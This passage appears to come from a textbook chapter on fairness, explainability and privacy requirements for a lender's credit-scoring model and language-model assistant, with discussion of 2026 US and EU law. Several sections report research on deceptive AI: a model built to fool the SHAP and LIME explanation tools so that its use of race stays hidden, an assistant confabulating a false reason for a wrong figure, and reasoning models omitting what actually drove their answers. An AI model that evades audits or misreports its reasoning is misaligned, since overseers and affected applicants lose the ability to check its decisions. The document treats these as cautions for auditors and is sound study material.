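The team can repair the data by correcting wrong values, adding more past borrowers from group B, or removing information that stands in for group membership. Deleting the group field alone achieves little if postcodes or first names reveal the group. But if the team deletes everything correlated with the group, it can lose useful information about repayment, so it has to test each change.

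Engineers can train a model for both accuracy and more equal error rates by adding a penalty for the gap between groups. This usually requires group labels for past borrowers, but the finished model need not use the applicant's group. The penalty can also reduce the gap by making results worse for group A without improving them for group B, so the team has to check each group's error rate as well as the gap.

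The lender's most direct repair is to change the decision rule, for example by approving group B from a score of 75 and group A from 80. Applicants who score 77 would then get different decisions depending on their ethnic origin, which is direct discrimination unless the law makes an exception. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, bans both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The directive leaves member states some room for positive action, so a lawyer has to check national law before the team tries separate cut-offs.

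Changes to the process are often legally safer because they can apply to everyone. For example, the lender can send every application scoring from 75 to 79 to a loan officer, or offer a smaller loan before refusing. It still needs to compare the groups' results afterwards, since officers may use their discretion unequally.

### US lending law in late 2026

In American law, "disparate impact" means unjustified unequal effects from a neutral rule. For decades, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed claims against a lender whose neutral practice harmed a protected group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice could not meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion violates the Act only if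 the lender designs or applies it as an intentional proxy for a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date.

The CFPB argues that the Act's text never refers to the effects of a lender's actions, and that liability for effects pushes lenders to balance results by race. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider effects, and warn that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers unequal effects. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have read the Act that way and two have assumed it, though the agency calls their reasoning thin.

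Two lawsuits now challenge the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An American lender therefore cannot assume that the agency's reading will last.

Other laws on unequal effects remain in force. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such effects, which matters for mortgages. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own rule in December 2025, which covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block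 it on 3 September, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled as of 4 September (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

These changes also limit how teams can fix unequal effects. A lower cut-off for one ethnic group remains intentional discrimination under the federal credit law. Lenders could once run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page lists race, colour, national origin and sex among the criteria these programmes may no longer use. Lenders also asked the agency to confirm that they may estimate applicants' backgrounds to check their own compliance, but it declined to address this in the rule. An American team should keep looking for unequal effects, but have a lawyer approve both the method and any fix.

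### Whether fairness costs accuracy

A team can make a model fairer without making it less accurate, because few teams have the most accurate model possible, and equally accurate models can make their mistakes about different people. People often conclude that every gain in fairness reduces accuracy because adding a fairness requirement to the most accurate model possible cannot make it more accurate and may make it less so.

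The lender's model is right about 8,760 of 10,000 applicants, or 87.6%. Suppose a second model approves the same number of defaulters but wrongly refuses 560 people in group A and 200 in group B, compared with the first model's 640 and 120. Its accuracy is also 87.6%, but it refuses 16.7% of the people in group B who would repay and 8.8% of those in group A. A data scientist who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first model.

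Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied models from real projects that allocate help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and substantially reduced the differences between groups with negligible loss of accuracy. However, they set a separate cut-off for each group, which a lender may not be free to do. The programmes they studied also provided help, whereas a loan made in error can harm the borrower.

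The cost also depends on the measure. Using American credit scores, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) estimated how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under three rules. The lender would keep about 93% if people who would repay had equal chances of approval across groups, 80% if both error rates were equal across groups, and 70% if approval rates were equal across groups. They took the scores as fixed, so they did not estimate what a lender could gain from better data or a different model.

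The lender can test how much accuracy it would lose by making its model fairer. It trains 50 versions with different settings and combinations of data, discards those more than half a percentage point less accurate than the best, and picks the one with the smallest difference in wrongful refusals between groups. It then tests that version on new cases, because the small difference may have been due to chance. If all 50 versions have similar gaps, the lender has reason to suspect the data or to accept that narrowing the gap will reduce accuracy.

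### Fairness in a language-model assistant

The payslip reader produces a number, so the lender can compare its error rate across languages and types of payslip. Unfair treatment is harder to measure in the assistant's conversations. The assistant may treat group B worse by mentioning payment breaks less often, giving vaguer answers or expressing more doubt about what customers tell it. Each reply may look fair on its own, and the lender usually does not know which group a customer belongs to.

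A paired test can reveal such differences. The tester sends the same question twice, changing only a detail that suggests a group, such as the customer's name or dialect, and compares what the customer would get from each reply. Language models vary their wording even when the question is identical, so the tester also sends unchanged questions twice to measure this variation. If the assistant mentions a payment break in 70% of replies to one name and 62% to the other, and identical questions produce differences of only one or two percentage points, the name probably affects the replies.

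Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) used this approach on mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Language models from three leading companies recommended refusal more often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals but only part of the gap in interest rates. An instruction in a prompt is still a weak safeguard. The models tested are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

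Identical wording is a poor requirement, because a customer who writes in simple language may need a simpler reply. The lender instead compares substance:

- *On 1,000 paired questions, the shares of replies that are correct and mention every option open to the customer differ by at most two percentage points between names associated with groups A and B.*
- *The same limit applies between standard language and the three most common dialects or second-language styles in customers' messages.*
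- *Reviewers from both groups find at most one demeaning reply in 5,000 sampled conversations.*

Names are an imperfect signal of ethnic origin, and the paired questions cover only situations testers thought of. The lender therefore also checks complaints and abandoned conversations by language, where it can do so without guessing anyone's origin.

### How teams handle fairness in practice

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for a study released in 2018. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, researchers concentrated on algorithms and numerical measures, while practitioners cared more about collecting better data and had to check for unfairness with little information about which groups people belonged to.

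Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on projects in 23 countries. Many recognised several aspects of fairness, but their teams often gave it lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features. The interviews are useful evidence about obstacles, but not about how common those obstacles are in lending, because only three participants worked in finance or banking, while others worked on subjects such as satellite images and wireless networks.

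Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, reviewed what practitioners and organisations publish outside academic journals. They took the first 100 results from each of four web searches, kept 65 sources and extracted 686 relevant passages. Only 78 passages helped define fairness requirements, compared with 231 about the causes of violations. The definitions mostly called for non-discrimination and equal treatment, so a team still has to choose how to measure fairness.

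Even researchers confuse these terms. Boufaied and colleagues use "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as synonyms in one passage and as conflicting measures in another. Nguyen and colleagues put equal approval of people who deserve it in the same category as statistical parity. At the lender, 90% of deserving applicants in each group are approved, but the overall approval rates are 76% and 62%. A team can avoid such confusion by stating in the requirement whom it counts and what it divides by, instead of naming the measure.

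## Explainability requirements for different readers

A refused applicant cannot check the lender's error rates, but can check the figures behind the refusal if the lender explains them. Loan officers, engineers and auditors also need explanations, and each has to do something different with them. The lender therefore writes a separate requirement for each reader, with invented limits:

| Reader | What they must be able to do | Requirement |
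|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Contest a mistake, or improve the next application | Of 100 test readers who get a refusal letter with a wrong figure and the correct documents, at least 90 find the error within five minutes and can say how to correct it |
| Loan officer | Spot an error before it affects a decision | At their normal workload, officers reject at least 90 of 100 planted wrong recommendations, and no fewer than they reject without the explanation |
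| Engineer | Find the cause of a fault | Using only the log, an engineer can reproduce any score from the past six months within an hour |
| Auditor | Verify that the stated reasons are the real ones | In at least 99 of 100 refusals, setting the main stated factor to the average for applicants who just pass raises the score more than doing so for any other factor |

A printout of 40 inputs and their weights would help an engineer, but an applicant would probably not notice that the income listed in it was wrong. The sentence "your income was too low" would help the applicant spot the error but would not give the engineer enough detail.

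None of these requirements covers whether readers want or like the explanation. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a "why-not mentality", in which people tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks. Watching what readers do with an explanation is more informative than asking whether they want one.

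### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

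The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter that gave "income" as its only reason could comply without telling the applicant who typed 1,500 that the lender had used the wrong figure.

The rule is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on applying it to AI. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists two circulars on refusal notices, both withdrawn in May 2025. One covered complex algorithms, and the other told lenders that they could not pick a reason from a CFPB sample form if that reason was inaccurate. The regulation and its official comments still require accurate reasons, so the withdrawal changes little for a careful lender.

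In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this requirement just by handing over an algorithm, but it may be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority weighs that claim against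 the customer's interest in the information.

A lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The same court held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a deployer must explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision and the decision's main elements. AlgoSoc points out that this right matters only when data protection law does not already provide one. At the lender, it might matter in a referred case, where a loan officer weighs the score against the applicant's documents. A manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) notes that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations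 must enable people to challenge decisions, which is a sensible test for the lender.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already covers the lender. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the amended Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including the part that contains Article 86, but the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. The lender has little reason to wait, because the data protection duty already applies. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also entitles applicants to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically, and national laws had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A lawyer should check the national version and the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the data protection rules on automated decisions.

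### Deriving reasons from a small score

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a table of points. The score is the sum of four entries, and the lender still refuses anyone below 80. The applicant with fortnightly pay has again typed 1,500 as their monthly income:

| Factor | Maximum | This applicant | Average of applicants who just pass | Average of all applicants |
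|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 30 | 8 | 21 | 19 |
| Payment history | 30 | 25 | 24 | 27 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Other debts | 22 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

The CFPB comments accept two ways of picking reasons from such a score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below people who just pass, or those on which the applicant falls furthest below all applicants. Compared with people who just pass, the applicant's differences are −13 for income, +1 for payment history, −1 for time in the job and +2 for other debts. Compared with all applicants, they are −11 for income, −2 for payment history, +3 for time in the job and +4 for other debts.

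Income ranks first either way, but the second factor changes from time in the job to payment history. The lender should leave out both of those second factors, because even with full points for everything except income, this applicant would score only 78. Income is the only factor that could have changed the decision on its own.

If an income of 2,300 is worth 18 points, the lender can write: "We used a monthly income of 1,500. We would have approved your loan if your income had been 2,300 or more and everything else had been the same. If 1,500 is wrong, you can correct it here." The applicant's actual income is 3,250, which is worth 30 points and gives a score of 92.

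### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Many credit models combine hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can find the reasons for a refusal by reading them. Engineers can use a separate program to compute an explanation afterwards.

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. Because that change can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

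Suppose the average score is 76. Knowing only that an applicant has a low income lowers the expected score to 68, knowing only that they have large debts lowers it to 74, and knowing both lowers it to 56. If income is considered first, it accounts for 8 of the lost points and debts for 12. If debts are considered first, they account for 2 and income for 18. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 13 points to income and 7 to debts. Ten of the 20 lost points arise only from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally. This is a reasonable convention, but the model contains no such split. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so programs sample some of them or use shortcuts that suit the type of model.

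For the points table, the order makes no difference, and SHAP gives the same numbers as the comparison with all applicants. That comparison can mislead because an applicant who scores 79, three points above the average, gets SHAP values that add up to +3 even though the lender refuses the loan. To explain a refusal, the lender should compare the applicant with people who just pass.

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision, such as the 2,300 in the letter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in 2017, partly because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the model's internals. It is easy to test by resubmitting the application with the change. But a program can propose changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older, or treat factors as separate when they are not. If someone raised their income to 3,250 by changing employers,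 they would gain 22 points for income but lose all 15 for time in the job. Their score would be 77, so the lender would refuse them again.

The lender suggests only changes that an applicant can make, and it checks their side effects. Because it retrains the model every quarter, it also states how long the advice is valid. It has to limit the detail in its explanations, since they can leak data or help people game the score.

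### Whether readable models are less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that lenders and courts should use readable models instead of explaining complicated ones. An explanation that always agreed with a complicated model would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. She also argued that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful data, such as income and past payments.

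There is fairly good evidence that readable models need not be less accurate on tabular data. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model sums a separate curve for each factor, much as the points table sums its entries. Reading a model can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model to predict deaths from pneumonia and saw that it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively, so using the model to decide who could go home would have been dangerous.

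The argument against readable models is that small losses of accuracy matter when a lender makes thousands of decisions. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets, and several predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard readable model. This is compatible with the results of Kruschel and colleagues, because the additive models they tested are more flexible than logistic regression. Readability is also a matter of degree, since nobody can take in a points table with 300 rows. Points tables are also unable to use images, such as scanned payslips, as input.

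Rudin's argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations. A statement such as "With an income of 2,300 we would have approved you" can be exactly true of a very complicated model because it describes only one case. It would help the applicant but not an engineer looking for the next fault.

The lender can settle the question for its own data by training both kinds of model. If the complicated model is right half a percentage point more often, it makes 50 more correct decisions a month out of 10,000. The lender must then weigh those against the faults its staff could find by reading the simpler model. If the difference is smaller than the variation between test samples, the lender should choose the simpler model.

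### True explanations and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and convincing if people believe it. A lender that asks customers to rate its explanation letters measures only how convincing they are, so a false explanation can score well.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that explanation tools can misreport how a model makes decisions. They built a model that based its predictions about criminal defendants on race, and designed it so that two such tools, SHAP and LIME, would name harmless factors instead. Both tools work by feeding a model artificial cases. The model detected many of these and used the harmless factors for them, while still using race for real defendants. The method was less effective against SHAP than against LIME. A lender is unlikely to deceive itself this way, but an auditor who receives only a supplier's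 explanations cannot rule it out. The auditor therefore needs to change the inputs of real applications and recompute the scores.

Even a faithful explanation can make a loan officer less careful. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy with the AI's help.

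Showing people the whole model may not help them catch its mistakes. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations can reduce this misplaced trust if checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this in five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes. Lending is a very different task, but the finding suggests showing the officer the income the model used next to the payslip, with the pay period highlighted, so that a mismatch takes seconds to see. A bar chart of 12 attributions gives the officer nothing to compare with the documents. The lender should test both displays with planted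 errors.

### Why a language model's account is not a record

Suppose the assistant reports an income of 5,000 from a payslip that shows 3,000, and a loan officer asks why. It might reply that it added a bonus to the basic salary, even if there was no bonus. The model generates this reply to fit the question, without looking up what happened inside it when it read the payslip.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

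Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a lender would need evidence about its own model before relying on the written reasoning.

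A model's written reasoning can still give engineers clues about its behavior. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models have more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is so hard that they need to write out the steps. But this text should not be the reason given in a refusal letter or the evidence in an audit.

The lender requires every reason in a letter to come from the scoring software's log. The assistant may reword a reason but may not add, remove or change a factor or figure. For the payslip reader, the log keeps the image, the part of the page the figure came from, the model version and the result of each check. An officer can then check the 5,000 figure against the page instead of asking the assistant.

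### How teams write these requirements

Practitioners struggle with explainability requirements even when they use established methods. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck, who thought aloud as they worked on a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. In groups, they elicited requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis. New groups then wrote the requirements as structured sentences, use case diagrams or graphs of how goals affect each other. Participants then checked the requirements through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with the law.

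Problems from the early steps carried over into later ones. Participants did not agree on what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they drifted towards performance and safety. When they wrote the requirements, they were unsure how to make them measurable. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. Only the groups comparing the requirements with the law explicitly raised regulation, and they had no legal expert to interpret it.

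These are early findings from one company, with two or three people using each method, so they cannot show which method works best. Nobody applied the same methods to another quality, such as speed, so some of the trouble may come from the methods or the participants' limited experience with AI. The confusion over what an explanation is for still suggests starting with the reader's task, as the lender's table does.

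Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline for wording requirements. They collected possible qualities of a good requirement from eight core sources, checked them in interviews with three developers and had 20 practitioners rate them. The guideline lists ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several overlap, but each comes with an instruction. For completeness, the writer states who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result. For singularity, the writer splits a requirement that has several goals.

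They also built a tool in which GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement and checks it against the guideline. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 111 to 85 seconds, though practice may explain some of the drop because everyone used the tool second. Eighteen developers then compared the results and found no significant difference in quality. One of the weakest drafts required explanations to make an app's interface "easier to understand", but did not specify which parts confused people or how to test the improvement.

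The guideline leaves out correctness and fit with the audience, because nobody can judge either from the text alone. This is reasonable for a writing aid, but a requirement can have all ten properties and still serve the wrong reader. The lender could use the guideline to split its earlier constraint on refusal letters into two:

- *When the software refuses an application, the letter states the monthly income that the software used.*
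- *When the software refuses an application, the letter contains a link through which the applicant can correct that income.*

A tester can check both in a minute. The lender still has to give the letter to 100 readers to find out whether applicants notice that 1,500 is wrong.

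## Resolving conflicts between requirements

A refusal letter that states what income would have been enough helps an honest applicant correct a mistake, but it also shows a dishonest one what income to claim next time. *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps* (Indykov, 2025) concluded that a change meant to improve one quality of a machine-learning product usually affects others, based on literature reviews and on interviews and case studies at four companies. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogued 10 notable interactions between aims such as privacy, fairness and accuracy. A team can often remove a conflict by changing the design, but when it can't, someone has to decide who will be worse off.

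### Fairness checks need sensitive data

The lender needs data on ethnic origin to check its fairness requirement. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, such as health or religion, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the lender can check fairness by sex and age more easily. Guessing ethnic origin from names does not avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing a sensitive fact can also count as sensitive.

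The AI Act originally made an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They widened it because bias can also come from how a company uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk list. The exception already covered the lender as the provider of its scoring model, so its main gain is that it can now check the assistant's chat as well. It can use the exception now, although most duties for the scoring model start in December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the wider exception does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

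The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias. The company must still follow the GDPR, and it must meet six further conditions:

| Condition in Article 4a | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | It tries such data first and notes where they fail |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security, including pseudonyms | It keeps the answers about ethnic origin under code numbers in a separate database that the scoring software cannot read |
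| Strict control and documentation of access | Two named analysts can open the database, and the software records each visit |
| No other party receives or sees the data | An outside auditor sends in a program and gets back only totals |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends, whichever comes first | It deletes the answers after six months at the latest |
| A written record of why the sensitive data were strictly necessary | An analyst writes down the reasons before collection starts |

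The EU's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind. According to the National Law Review, they called for strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards in a joint opinion of January 2026.

The condition about synthetic data is hard to apply because generating realistic records that include ethnic origin requires real ones first. The synthetic data can also misrepresent the group that the check is meant to protect. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that when a program modelled each group separately under strong privacy, the synthetic data became less useful and put the smaller group at a disadvantage. A fairness check on such data could miss a real gap or report one that does not exist.

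Strict necessity also suggests collecting no more answers than the test needs. If the lender wrongly refuses about 10% of applicants who would repay, it needs answers from about 1,700 of these applicants in each group to measure the gap between the groups to within two percentage points, with 95% certainty. Group B has about 1,200 such applicants a month, so this would take six weeks even if everyone answered. Some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Under the deletion rule, the lender may also have to ask a new set of applicants each quarter, when it retrains its model.

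### Differential privacy can cost small groups more accuracy

The random noise that differential privacy adds distorts a small group's results more than a large group's. At an epsilon of 0.1, the average error is about 10 people, which changes a rate by about 0.1 percentage points among group A's 8,000 applicants and by 0.5 points among group B's 2,000. The lender's fairness requirement allows a gap of only 0.5 points between the groups.

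Private training also limits how far any one record can change the model. Records from a small or unusual group tend to produce larger changes because the model does not yet predict them well, so the limit removes more of their influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to classify gender from photographs and found that private training widened the accuracy gap between black and white faces. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives the effect mathematically from the limit on each record, the size of the group and differences in the features.

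Private training can sharply reduce a model's accuracy for a small subgroup. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, compared ordinary and private versions of a model that combines many decision trees. They divided people by group and by actual outcome. In a synthetic dataset, the rarest of the four resulting subgroups made up about 2% of the records, and private training cut accuracy for it by 25 percentage points. Accuracy for the other three changed by about two points or less.

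The pattern was different on real data from a bank's marketing campaign. Among people with the favourable outcome, accuracy fell by 40 points in one group and 35 in the other, while it rose slightly for everyone else. A lender therefore can't assume that private training would harm only group B, because it might harm good applicants in both groups. Some fairness measures improved under private training, often because accuracy had fallen and the groups' results had become more alike.

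Part of the damage can come from poor settings. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained neural networks at an epsilon of 5. They first copied settings, such as the learning speed, from the best ordinary model, and then searched for settings that suited private training. Two of their six datasets show how much the result can vary. One contains American defendants and whether they were rearrested. The other contains handwritten digits, from which the researchers had removed about 90% of the eights:

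| | Ordinary training | Private, copied settings | Private, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants: overall accuracy | 65.3% | 54.6% | 64.8% |
| Defendants: accuracy gap between men and women | 4.9 points | 11.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Digits: overall accuracy | 97.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Digits: accuracy gap between twos and eights | 8.8 points | 33.4 points | 36.3 points |

New settings removed the conflict on this measure for the defendants but not for the digits. The choice of measure matters too. For the defendants, the gap in error rates was 7 points with the copied settings, 24 under ordinary training and 29 with the new settings. The model with the smallest gap was also the least accurate, apparently because it made nearly the same prediction for everyone. Searching for settings also reveals a little about the data, so a careful team counts the search towards its epsilon.

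Results were more encouraging on a dataset for predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces figures for a network trained for both privacy and fairness at an epsilon of 0.1. It was right 83.0% of the time, and its rates of favourable predictions differed by 4.8 percentage points between groups. The ordinary network was right 84.1% of the time, with a gap of 13.1 points. The network trained only for fairness was less accurate, at 79.3%, than the one trained for both. Privacy training adds noise, which should not normally improve accuracy, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

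Fairness methods can also weaken privacy. Strobel and Shokri describe an experiment on law school admissions in which a stricter fairness rule made it easier to tell which members of the disadvantaged group were in the training data. They say this happened because the model had to memorise more of that group's records to predict them equally well. They call the conflict between privacy and fairness fundamental, and cite a proof that in some cases no model can be both differentially private and exactly fair.

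Suleymanov and colleagues disagree that fairness and privacy inherently conflict. The same kind of fairness method lowered the privacy risk when the model combined many trees, but did poorly with single decision trees, the type used in the law school experiment. The two sets of results are compatible, because exact fairness may be impossible under differential privacy, but a lender that allows a small gap may still find a combination that works.

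The lender can reduce the conflict by choosing settings for private training and adding records of more past borrowers from group B. If the membership attack fails for every borrower, the lender can also train the scoring model without differential privacy and protect its data in other ways.

### Explanations can reveal data or help people cheat

An explanation can reveal who was in the training data. Strobel and Shokri explain that, with some methods that rate each input's influence, high ratings suggest the model is unsure, because a small change in the input would change its answer. An attacker can use these ratings to infer whether someone's data was used in training, even if the lender never shows the model's confidence.

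Explanations that use real people as examples are riskier. A letter that said "you resemble a borrower who defaulted, a 41-year-old nurse with a loan of 7,350" would reveal that borrower's record. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that unusual people from minority groups face a higher risk, partly because explanations are more likely to include them. The lender avoids most of this risk by stating only the applicant's own figures and a rounded threshold. The lender also repeats the membership attack using the letters as well as the scores.

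Explanations can also help applicants cheat. If the lender's letter gives 2,300 as the income that would have been enough, a dishonest applicant can type 2,300. The lender can guard against this by accepting a new income only if it matches the salary payments that the bank reports. Keeping the threshold secret would also hide it from applicants who made an honest mistake. The lender can freely advise people to pay off another debt, because doing so actually makes them safer borrowers. It leaves its fraud detection rules out of the letters, since they would help only people who want to evade them.

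Someone could also submit 50 fake applications and work out the whole points table from the replies. To prevent this, the lender checks an applicant's identity before it gives detailed reasons, and flags anyone who applies more than three times in a month. An honest applicant who keeps correcting and resubmitting a form may therefore have to wait for a loan officer.

Explainability can conflict with fairness too. A points table is easier to read if it puts all incomes from 1,500 to 2,000 in one band, but this hurts applicants at the top of the band. If good borrowers in group B cluster there, the simpler table puts that group at a disadvantage. Ferry and colleagues cite a proof that for a broad class of simplifications that ignore group membership, some more complex model is both fairer and more accurate. The proof does not show how to find that model with limited data, but a data scientist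 can easily try splitting one band. Ferry and colleagues also report that suggested changes can require more effort from one group than from another, so the lender compares how much extra income it asks of groups A and B in its letters.

### Logs kept for safety and security hold personal data

The lender needs logs to reproduce a disputed score, find customers who received a wrong date and investigate attacks. Keeping all logs forever would make these tasks easier, but the lender's privacy requirements forbid it.

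The lender can reduce this conflict by separating the logs by purpose:

- The scoring log keeps each score's inputs and model version for six months, under a code number. Engineers can reproduce a score without knowing whose it is, and a different team holds the list that links codes to names.
- The security log records each action that the software refused and the time, but not the customer's message.
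- The conversation log deletes its text after 30 days, unless an alert or a complaint concerns that conversation. Staff then move it to a restricted case file for up to a year.

If alerts and complaints concern 0.5% of the 50,000 monthly conversations, the case files will hold 3,000 conversations after a year, compared with 600,000 if the lender kept them all. But if the lender discovers an attack on day 45 that caused no alert, the text will be gone. The lender will still be able to see which actions the software refused, but not what the attacker wrote.

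### Safety filters can block some customers more often

A filter that looks for abusive or suspicious messages can mistake unfamiliar language for a threat. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap and colleagues, 2019) tested models trained on tweets that people had rated. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, because the raters were insensitive to the dialect. Those models are now old, but a newer filter could learn the same fault from its own training examples.

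An overall error rate can hide a higher error rate for some customers. Suppose the lender's filter wrongly stops 1% of the 45,000 conversations in standard language and 4% of the 5,000 in a dialect or second-language style. It would wrongly stop 450 and 200 conversations respectively, or 1.3% of the total, which looks acceptable. Raising the filter's threshold for everyone would help customers who write in a dialect or second-language style but let more attacks through.

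The lender has a better option because its security does not depend on the filter. When the filter flags a message, the software can suspend all changes to the account until an employee reviews the message, while the assistant continues to answer general questions. A customer whose message is wrongly flagged has to wait for a new payment date. The team measures this delay separately for each dialect, along with the share of real threats that the filter misses.

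### Requirements that help each other

Some measures help with more than one requirement. Collecting only records of salary payments instead of full bank statements helps both privacy and security, and printing the income in the refusal letter helps both fairness and explainability.

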